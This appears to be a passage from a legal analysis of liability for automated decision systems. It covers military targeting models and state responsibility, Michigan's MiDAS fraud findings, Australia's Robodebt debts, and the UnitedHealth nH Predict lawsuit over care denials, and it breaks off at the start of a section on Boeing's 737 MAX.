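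The International Court of Justice never decided the point. Iran sued in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, without admitting legal responsibility. The rate was $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not.

Crowe called the engagement one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis in battle, which makes it harder to argue that the Navy had ignored a known defect. But if another crew had misread the same display a year later, Iran could have cited the Navy's own investigation report as proof that the Navy knew about the problem and had a proposed remedy.

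### A State that fields a model with recorded errors

Suppose an army adopts a targeting model after tests show that the model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks. The army then destroys an ambulance and kills the crew. If a soldier approved the strike, it is easy to attribute to the State, because armed forces are organs of the State. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

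Even if the weapon selected the ambulance without an operator, there is still a human decision to attribute to the State. The International Law Commission's commentary points out that a State acts, or fails to act, only through people. Here, people chose to field the weapon and failed to restrict or withdraw it after the tests. Removing the analysts therefore doesn't protect the State, although it may protect a colonel from prosecution.

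A contractor's conduct is harder to attribute to a State. Under the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the State must have controlled the operation in which the wrong occurred. General support for a group, even with substantial money and equipment, is not enough. An engineer who lowers the model's threshold on an officer's orders acts for the State, but one who introduces a bug during a routine update at the company's office probably doesn't. Even then, the State may be responsible for its officers' decision to use the update without testing it. Similarly, under the climate opinion, a State's failure to regulate private polluters can count as its own conduct, although their emissions do not.

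The army's legal duties begin before the first strike. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a State that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own rules. An army that builds its attacks around a model has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if the model only proposes targets and so is arguably not a weapon itself. It would make little sense to review a missile carefully but not the software that proposes its target. The same reasoning suggests a new review whenever an update substantially changes how the model makes mistakes.

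A State can breach Article 36 even if no harm results, whereas it breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. A State that recklessly fields a poor model but is lucky would therefore escape responsibility under the duty to prevent. The Article 36 review can also become evidence. If the lawyers approve the model on condition that an analyst checks every flagged ambulance, and commanders drop the check to save time, the State will have difficulty claiming that the check was not feasible.

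The State does not have to publish its review, so the victim's government has much the same problem Britain had in 1946. The attacker holds the model, its test results and the record of approvals. *Corfu Channel* helps the claimant by allowing inferences from circumstances, including a failure to investigate. The judges also said that a State on whose territory an unlawful act has occurred may have to explain it, and can't just reply that it doesn't know what happened. By analogy, an army should not be able to answer a claim by saying that nobody understands why the model flagged the ambulance.

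This helps only so far, because the inferences must leave no reasonable doubt and a State can have a legitimate reason for secrecy. In the same case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it.

The rules are also more lenient towards a State that supplies the model to an ally. Under Article 16 of the Commission's Articles, a State that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. A supplier that has read the test report knows that the model confuses ambulances with trucks, but may not know that the ally has stopped checking the model's flags. If aid workers then report several destroyed ambulances and the supplier keeps sending updates, the supplier will find it much harder to deny that it knew.

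### What the State would have to pay

Since nobody can restore the dead, reparation for a fatal strike mostly means compensation. The causation test in *Bosnian Genocide* could make compensation hard to obtain if the State's only breach was a missing review. Suppose an army mistakenly kills 100 ambulance crews in separate attacks, and a proper review would have prevented half of those attacks. Fifty crews died because of the missing review, but no family can prove that its relative was among them. If judges require each claimant to show that a review would have saved that particular victim, the State could owe nothing for any of the 100 attacks.

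This problem has two answers. First, if the attack on the ambulance was itself unlawful, the claimant doesn't have to prove what a review would have found, because the State's missile plainly caused the deaths. Second, the Court has become more willing to estimate damage. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for an occupation and war, although the evidence did not allow an exact count of the victims. Judges who took that approach in the ambulance example could award a sum that reflects about 50 lost crews and leave the claimant's government to distribute it.

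Compensation doesn't correct the model, so the injured State can also ask for guarantees of non-repetition, such as withdrawing the software until a new test shows that it can recognise ambulances. The judges in *Bosnian Genocide* refused to order guarantees because Bosnia's evidence of future danger was too weak. A recorded error that nobody has fixed would be better evidence, since the same model would probably make the same mistake.

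### Claims that no court can compel

One objection is that much of this law is unenforceable. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both States consent, and States whose armed forces have advanced targeting models often have not given general consent. Britain and Albania agreed to submit their dispute. Bosnia could sue only under the Genocide Convention, so the Court could not rule on other violations of the law of war. Iran has fewer options over Minab than it had over Flight 655, partly because in 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from their 1955 treaty of friendship. Perez also expects American responsibility for Minab to be difficult to enforce.

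A State that wins its case may still wait decades for payment. In December 1949, the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000. Albania refused until 1992, when the two governments settled for $2 million.

A State owes reparation even without a court, and States sometimes comply, as Uganda did when it started paying the Congo in 2022. An injured State may also take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, but it may not respond with force or with reprisals against protected civilians. Countermeasures give a large trading partner some leverage, but Iran has few dealings with the United States left to suspend.

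Citizens harmed by their own government's model can often sue in their national courts, but foreigners bombed from abroad usually can't, because States have immunity in each other's courts and the attacker's courts are reluctant to review military operations. The families of the dead at Minab will therefore probably depend on a settlement between the two governments, as did the families of those killed on Flight 655, who waited more than seven years for one.

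## Automated fraud and debt findings in Michigan and Australia

No court can order the United States to pay the families in Minab, but people in Michigan and Australia were able to sue their own governments. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide which claimants had committed fraud, and most of those findings were wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and claimed debts without a legal basis from about 433,000 people. Evidence of the errors built up while both systems were running. Both governments eventually paid compensation, but the officials in charge largely avoided personal liability.

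### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, with private contractors in 2011. The agency wanted the software to decide as much of each claim as possible. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals ruling, describes how the system worked according to the claimants who sued. MiDAS compared what people had reported with records from employers and government bodies. It automatically found fraud if someone had reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned wages.

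MiDAS also sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't explain why they were suspected of fraud. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud, according to FindLaw's text of a 2023 ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The questionnaires went to online accounts, which many people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits.

The wage rule wrongly treated quarterly wages as if they had been earned evenly across every week of the quarter. Suppose a roofer earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other seven. The average over all 13 weeks is about $460 a week, so the roofer appears to have hidden income in every week of unemployment. Staff made the same mistake. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)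 describes the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review of cases that the computer had identified but staff had also handled. The agency had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the findings it reversed.

Even a real discrepancy would not have proved fraud, which requires an intention to mislead. Claimants may have made a mistake, and a missing reply does not show what they intended.

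*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes the case of Grant Bauserman, one of the people accused through MiDAS. He had collected benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had qualified for the benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned his money.

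### What the agency could have known at the time

MiDAS made 53,633 fraud findings before the agency stopped automatic decisions in August 2015. After Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, asked for an inquiry, the agency reviewed 22,427 of them. It found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% is a false discovery rate, like the 10% reported for Lavender.

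The error rate for all the automatic findings was somewhat lower. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, reported that the agency had finished a larger review by August 2017 and reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. If the first 22,427 cases were among them, the error rate in the rest was about 74%. According to SBAM, the agency also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in which the computer had referred the case to an investigator. Human review probably helped, although the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. It was still a poor safeguard, because investigators had wrongly confirmed fraud in nearly half of these findings.

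The 93% figure can't prove what an official knew in 2014, because nobody had calculated any of these percentages while MiDAS was deciding cases. Appeals provide better evidence. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge rose to more than 26,000 in April 2015. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor published that figure after the automatic findings had ended, but the agency was a party to the appeals and could have counted its losses as they happened.

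The lost appeals gave the agency reason to know of a serious problem, even though the exact figure came later. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, so a high loss rate on appeal doesn't show that most findings are wrong, but the agency should still have measured the error rate. If the true rate was 85% and staff had checked 100 findings at random, they would have had well under a one in a thousand chance of finding fewer than 70 mistakes. A few days' work would have shown that the system was failing.

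### Suing Michigan and suing its officials

Bauserman and others claimed that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing, in violation of the state constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in their favour by four votes to three. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the decision covered about 40,000 workers.

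The majority held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, with two exceptions. They can't if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The state is also liable for what its agents do, whether or not they were following an official policy. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a claim for damages.

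The court assumed that the allegations were true because it was deciding whether the claim could go ahead. The kind of claim it allowed was very useful to the victims because they had to show that the agency took their money without giving them a fair chance to object, but not that it owed them a duty of care or that any official knew how often MiDAS was wrong. In October 2022 the agency agreed to settle for $20 million, on top of the $20.8 million in refunds that had followed its own review.

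Patti Cahoo and other claimants brought a separate federal case against 19 agency employees and three contractors. American officials in such cases can claim qualified immunity, a defence under which they have to pay damages only if they violated a right that was already clearly established in law.

In 2019 the federal appeals court refused to grant immunity on the main claim. The Supreme Court had held in 1970 that the government must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, and the appeals court saw no reason why using a computer should change that. But by 2023 only four claimants were left, and the evidence showed that none of them had lost benefits they were still receiving, because the agency had accused them through MiDAS after their payments ended. The agency had sent them notices, given them 30 days to protest, and taken their money months or years later.

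The two remaining officials were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency from April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who had headed its policies and procedures group. The appeals judges found no earlier case that clearly made this procedure unlawful, so they granted both officials immunity. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

Qualified immunity depends on how clear the law was, and has little to do with what an official knew about the system's mistakes. The defence would have worked just as well if a supervisor had read a report giving the 93% figure. Supporters of immunity argue, with some reason, that officials shouldn't have to pay personally for guessing wrong on an unsettled point of law. But the judges gave the two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, so the point remained unsettled and a supervisor who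 used similar forms in future could raise the same defence. Officials who introduce unfamiliar systems are especially likely to benefit, because courts have had fewer chances to rule on similar ones.

### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt made much the same mistake as MiDAS on a larger scale. Australian benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took the tax office's figure for a person's income over a longer period, divided it evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Justice Bernard Murphy describes the method in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

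Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits and truthfully reports that she has no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the first A$100 of income in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit and that every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

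Her tax record shows only her total income for the year, A$26,000. The system averages this to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. At that income her benefit would have been A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. This produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the debt would have been genuine, but the tax record would have looked the same. Even better software couldn't have distinguished an honest claimant from a dishonest one using only a yearly total. It would have needed payslips or other evidence of when she was paid.

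The scheme left the claimant to find that evidence. A letter asked her to confirm or correct the tax office's figures, and one version gave her 28 days. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the system used the average. Murphy notes that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

The government later admitted that it had no legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion of them and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. All the debts were invalid, but some of the people had been overpaid and would have owed money on a proper calculation. The government cancelled the debts and refunded the payments without working out how many people had owed nothing, so these figures don't give an error rate like Michigan's.

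### The warnings in date order

The government expected the package of measures including Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Warnings about averaging predated the scheme. The table draws on Murphy's judgment, the findings of a 2023 Royal Commission that the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes at length, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

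| Date | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Policy staff added that the debts might be wrong | The Department of Social Services, which passed its concerns to the Department of Human Services |
| February 2015 | A briefing recorded the advice that the scheme would need new legislation | Scott Morrison, the social services minister, and Marise Payne, the human services minister |
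| Early 2017 | Public criticism grew, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated | Both departments and Alan Tudge, by then the human services minister |
| By 30 May 2017 | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions | The Department of Human Services, whose debts the tribunal was reviewing |
| 2018 | The head of the Department of Human Services raised concerns about whether the scheme was lawful | The department's chief counsel |
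| 27 November 2019 | In a test case, *Amato*, the government accepted that an averaged debt was invalid | The public |

The table omits Morrison's Cabinet colleagues because the proposal they approved in 2015 contained no warning. It didn't mention averaging or any legal risk, and it said no new legislation was necessary.

Twenty-nine tribunal decisions rejected the method the department was using on everyone, so they cast doubt on hundreds of thousands of debts, not just those under review. One well-reasoned ruling against a method is a stronger warning than many reversals on individual facts. The government neither changed the scheme in response nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. Murphy thought that doing either could have avoided much of the hardship.

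### Why negligence failed and restitution worked

Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients began a class action in November 2019. A year later, on the first day of the trial, the government agreed to settle for A$112 million. A judge has to approve such a settlement, so Murphy assessed how each claim would probably have fared at trial, rather than making findings on it.

He thought the negligence claim was weak because the government probably didn't owe the claimants a duty of care. Without a duty, it doesn't matter how careless the officials were or how many warnings they had. Australian courts had repeatedly held that the social security agencies owe no such duty when they decide claims, mainly because parliament has already given people several levels of review, ending in a tribunal. If claimants could also sue for negligence, they could reopen decisions that parliament meant the tribunal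 to correct.

Courts are also cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss, since one careless decision can affect an unlimited number of people. Murphy was not persuaded by this second argument here, because the government knew, or could find out, exactly whom it was pursuing and roughly what they stood to lose.

Robodebt also exposes a weakness in the argument from review. A tribunal can cancel one person's debt but can't make a department stop using the same method on everyone else, so review helped the people in those 29 cases but not those who never appealed. Murphy accepted that the earlier cases concerned somewhat different duties, but still thought a court was unlikely to recognise a new duty.

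The claim for unjust enrichment had much better prospects. The claimants had to show that the government had received their money without a lawful basis, which it had more or less admitted. They did not have to prove knowledge or carelessness. But the claim could recover only what the government had gained, and the government had refunded most of the money by the time of the settlement. The remainder was mainly interest, which Murphy thought would probably come to between A$40 million and A$119 million. The claim did not cover distress, such as lost sleep or the shame of being called a cheat.

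### Whether ministers and officials knew

The claimants also asked for exemplary damages, the Australian term for punitive damages, arguing that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy said it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister, at different points, that many people on benefits don't earn a steady wage. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was illegal, and remarked that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

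This was a judgment about the documents the claimants' lawyers had at the time. Neither side planned to call the ministers or senior officials as witnesses. The law of evidence also requires a court to consider how serious an allegation is before accepting it, which makes deliberate illegality harder to prove than carelessness.

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made many thousands of further documents public. It found that Morrison knew in February 2015 that the scheme involved averaging and that his department had advised that it needed new legislation. A few weeks later he took his colleagues a proposal stating that no new legislation was needed. The Commission considered that he should have asked why the advice had changed, and wrote that he "chose not to inquire". It concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable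 illegality had become apparent by early 2017, when the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it.

These findings gave the claimants the basis for a new claim, misfeasance in public office. Justice Jonathan Beach sets out what they would have had to prove. A public officer must have done something beyond their legal power while purporting to do their job. The officer must have known it was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The officer must also have intended to harm the claimant, known that harm was likely, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk. The act must have caused the damage.

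Misfeasance in public office has a demanding mental element because the tort concerns abuse of power. Officials often exceed their powers by honestly misreading a complicated statute, and the normal remedy is for a court to declare the decision invalid. If officials were also liable when they merely should have known better, the tort would become negligence without a duty of care. A misfeasance claimant does not need to prove that duty because the official's state of mind justifies liability.

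An official who had read the 2014 advice, suspected that averaging was illegal and carried on could therefore be liable. Having the advice on file without reading it probably wouldn't be enough, even though it might satisfy the "had reason to know" standard in command responsibility. The claimants also had to show that one person had all the necessary knowledge. As in a prosecution over Minab, they couldn't combine a lawyer's doubts about the legislation with a manager's awareness that people were suffering, though the international rules on States are less strict.

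Beach thought that if the claimants had proved an official's state of mind, it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for its officials, who had been running a government programme for the government's benefit. He also considered the case for misfeasance stronger from 2017, when the problems were well known, than in 2015. That seems right, because the 2014 advice was cautious and came before the scheme had harmed anyone, whereas by mid-2017 the officials had tribunal rulings, public complaints and a system that was still issuing debts.

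The government settled this claim too. Under a 2025 agreement, which Beach approved in June 2026, it is to pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of the A$112 million from the first settlement. People who repaid an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which can cover psychiatric illness. Some relatives and others close to people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether any of the officials had committed misfeasance.

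The National Anti-Corruption Commission came closest to judging individuals. In March 2026 it published its findings on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people.

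Morrison was one of the four. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading. The Royal Commission judged him more harshly, but it was answering a different question. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question, and so fall short of what his office requires, without acting corruptly. To treat that failure as equivalent to knowledge, a court would need evidence that he avoided asking because he feared the answer, not just that he trusted his officials too much.

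The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions and statements from the commission's investigation.

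## UnitedHealth and the alleged 90 per cent error rate in care denials

Claimants in Michigan and Australia could argue that their governments had no right to the money they took, but older Americans who accuse a private insurer of using a model to cut off their care have had to rely on the wording of their insurance policies. Their lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the company knew its model had a 90% error rate. News reports and social media posts have repeated the figure since, although it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong.

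### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The plans cover medically necessary care after a hospital stay, such as nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this care using its tool nH Predict. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay and gives a target discharge date.

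The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth treated this estimate as a limit. They allege that staff had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, which is less than five hours for a single 20-day stay, and that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing facility after about two and a half weeks of physiotherapy. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

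The company denies that the model decides anything. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) quotes it as calling the tool a guide to the help a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives a fuller account. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the predictions to plan discharges, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.

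The coordinators also use them to help set the date of the next coverage review. Each review is another chance to end payment. If physicians wrongly ended 5% of stays at each review, a patient's risk of a wrong denial would rise from 5% with one review to about 14% with three. A model that brought reviews forward could therefore increase the number of wrong denials, even if the physicians making the decisions never looked at its predictions.

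### What the 90% measures

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to posts that were still presenting the 90% error rate as breaking news in September 2026. The amended complaint uses that phrase in its introduction, but the supporting paragraph alleges more narrowly that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. The allegation is made "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when their clients believe something but don't know it first-hand. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported the figure as the rate of reversal by the judges alone.

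On either version, the 90% describes only the denials that patients appealed, and according to the complaint, roughly 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

To narrow the range, one would need to know how much more likely patients are to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one. If they are *k* times as likely, and appeals always reach the right answer, the share of denials that are wrong is 9 / (9 + *k*), because successful appeals outnumber failed ones nine to one.

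| How likely a wrongly denied patient is to appeal, compared with a correctly denied one | Wrong denials out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | About 94,700 |
| Equally likely | 90,000 |
| 10 times as likely | About 47,400 |
| 100 times as likely | About 8,300 |
| 1,000 times as likely | About 900 |

The 90% figure is right only if patients with strong and weak cases are equally likely to appeal. Patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal, and their doctors have more reason to help them, which suggests a lower error rate. But the patients who most need care may be the least able to fill in forms. Darlene Buckner won an appeal after heart surgery, but a hospital case worker had filed it for her.

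The 0.2% appeal rate is also doubtful, because the complaint takes it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, not Medicare Advantage plans. If 10% of patients appealed and 90% of them won, between 9% and 99% of denials would be wrong. The minimum is higher, but the range is still far too wide to show how the insurer performed.

A reversal doesn't always show that the denial was wrong, either. The plaintiffs allege that when a case reaches an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay, so that no patient gets far enough to sue. People insured by Humana make a similar allegation about the same tool, according to a *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) in their case. If the allegation is true, many reversals at that level show only that the insurer chose to pay rather than argue. The allegation helps the plaintiffs explain why they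 never completed the appeals process, but it weakens their use of the 90% as an error rate.

Several of the named plaintiffs also lost before the independent organisations that hear the first appeals. Carol Clemens lost every appeal the complaint describes, and Frank Perry lost appeals over three separate stays. Glennette Kell won in September 2023 but lost an appeal against a new denial two weeks later. These few cases can't disprove the 90% figure, and the reviewers may have been wrong, but the reversal rate may well differ greatly between levels of appeal.

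### The sample that would settle it

An insurer could measure its error rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of all its denials, including those that patients did not appeal. The doctors would apply Medicare's criteria to each file as it stood on the day of the denial, without knowing the model's prediction or the outcome of any appeal. A sample of 400 files would normally give an error rate within five percentage points of the one the doctors would find by reviewing every denial.

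This would measure the errors in the insurer's decisions, which may not be the model's errors. nH Predict estimates a number of days, so its error is the difference between that number and the days the patient needed. Comparing predictions with actual stays could hide this error. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted date and the patient can't afford to stay, the patient leaves on that date and the prediction looks accurate, even if the patient needed more days.

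Comparing denials before and after UnitedHealth adopted the model would not be enough either. UnitedHealth says it first used nH Predict for these plans in July 2019, but naviHealth took over the management of post-acute care at the same time, so any change could have come from the new managers instead of the software. A better test would hide the predictions from a randomly chosen half of the coordinators and compare the denials that followed in each group.

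### When reversals are notice

A high reversal rate doesn't measure the model's error rate, but it can give an insurer reason to investigate. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth knew the model was inaccurate because reviewers reversed so many denials. The reversals fit the "had reason to know" standard better, because an insurer can know that most appealed denials are reversed without knowing that most denials are wrong. As with the lost appeals in Michigan, the sensible response would have been to check a sample of the cases nobody had appealed.

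Such a check would not be expensive. At an hour a file, 400 files would take each of naviHealth's 122 physicians a little over three hours, although outside reviewers would be more convincing. An insurer might reply that it concedes small claims because a hearing costs more than the care. That would be a good explanation if it had recorded its reasons at the time. If it had conceded nine cases in ten without recording why, it could not tell which denials it dropped to save money and which it dropped because they were wrong, and a court could reasonably treat that as carelessness.

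A Senate investigation provided another warning in October 2024, when it found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase might mean that the insurer was refusing necessary care, or that it had previously paid for unnecessary care. Again, only a review of the files could show which was true. The company points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs.

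### Why the contract claims survived

Notice of this kind would normally matter most in a claim for negligence or insurer bad faith. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed the claims of that type in February 2025. Judge John Tunheim was deciding whether the case could continue, so he assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

UnitedHealth first argued that the patients had to finish Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing. Tunheim agreed that the requirement applied and that none of the patients had met it, but he waived it. The company had allegedly issued new denials whenever patients won and paid the few claims that got near the end, so finishing the process was virtually impossible. Some patients had also suffered harm that later payment could not repair.

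The second obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law can displace state law. The Medicare Act's standards supersede state law on Medicare Advantage plans. Under a 2021 appeals ruling, a state-law claim fails if it would regulate the same subject matter as those standards or frustrate their purpose. Federal rules already govern what the plans cover and how they make coverage decisions.

The bad-faith claim failed because it would have required the court to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. A claim of negligence per se, which treats breach of a statute as proof of carelessness, failed along with the other claims based on state insurance and competition statutes. The plaintiffs had not brought an ordinary negligence claim, but it would probably have met the same objection as the bad-faith claim, since the court would have had to decide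 what a reasonable insurer would do. Even unjust enrichment, the strongest claim against Robodebt, failed here, because the court would have had to decide which treatments the insurer owed its members.

Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that its clinical services staff and physicians made decisions about their care, and had not mentioned artificial intelligence. The court could decide these claims just by comparing what the company did with what it had promised. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of the terms in those documents.

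Neither the model's error rate nor the company's knowledge of it is therefore an element of the contract claim. UnitedHealth could be liable if nH Predict made the decisions in place of clinicians, even if every prediction was accurate. If physicians really made each decision, the company would have kept this promise, even if the model was usually wrong and the company's managers knew it.

Care coordinators are presumably "clinical services staff", so UnitedHealth could say it kept its promise even if a nurse adopted the model's estimate. The plaintiffs could answer that a nurse who risks dismissal for disagreeing with a model is not making a decision. The duty of good faith may help the plaintiffs, because it generally stops a party from following the letter of a contract while depriving the other side of its benefit. Records of how long physicians spent on each file, and how often they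 disagreed with the predicted date, would be useful evidence for either side.

Contract law also gives insurers an incentive to promise less. If the insurer had told members in their policies that software might determine their coverage, these plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case. Federal rules would still require the insurer to consider each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, but patients would mostly have to enforce those rules through the appeals process, which Tunheim found futile on the facts alleged.

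### Internal documents and the position in late 2026

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in decisions about the named plaintiffs' nursing care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents going back to 2017. These include documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company must also produce performance and disciplinary records for care coordinators and identify the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members.

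Elkins did not order the company to produce the model's source code, data or rules, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. She also accepted that the company does not use nH Predict in inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, since the plaintiffs offered no evidence that it did. The material she did order should reveal a good deal about how staff used the model, but the plaintiffs will find it hard to test the model itself. The board's papers may show whether anyone at the company noticed the reversals and asked for an audit.

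The parties have since argued about damages. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients say one measure of their loss is the extra premium they paid for a clinician review they did not receive. The court could use this measure without deciding whether each denial was medically wrong, but it may produce small sums. Kell paid $130 a month for her plan. If the promised review accounted for $10 of that, she would recover $120 for a year, although she says the denials cost her about $10,000. The patients also claim compensation for the breach itself, but working out what each should have received could lead the court back towards the questions that federal law reserves.

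UnitedHealth wants to answer the premium claim with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the company had raised it too late, and cited an earlier ruling that the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. Elkins allowed the company to add the defence on 1 September 2026, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), but did not decide whether it would succeed.

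She also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to let the case proceed as a class action, and had given December 2027 as the expected trial-ready date. Both dates may now be later.

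## Boeing 737 MAX and what directors must monitor

The patients in the UnitedHealth case have sued companies, so a win would not make any director pay. American law has separate rules for the people who run a company, and the case of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how far those rules extend. Automated flight-control software on this airliner contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in total, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Between the crashes, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), forecast about 15 more if nobody corrected the software, but let the planes keep flying.

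### Software that relied on one sensor

Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit by Boeing's stockholders, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The judge, Zurn (2021), had to assume that their allegations were true, but many of the allegations came from Boeing's own records.

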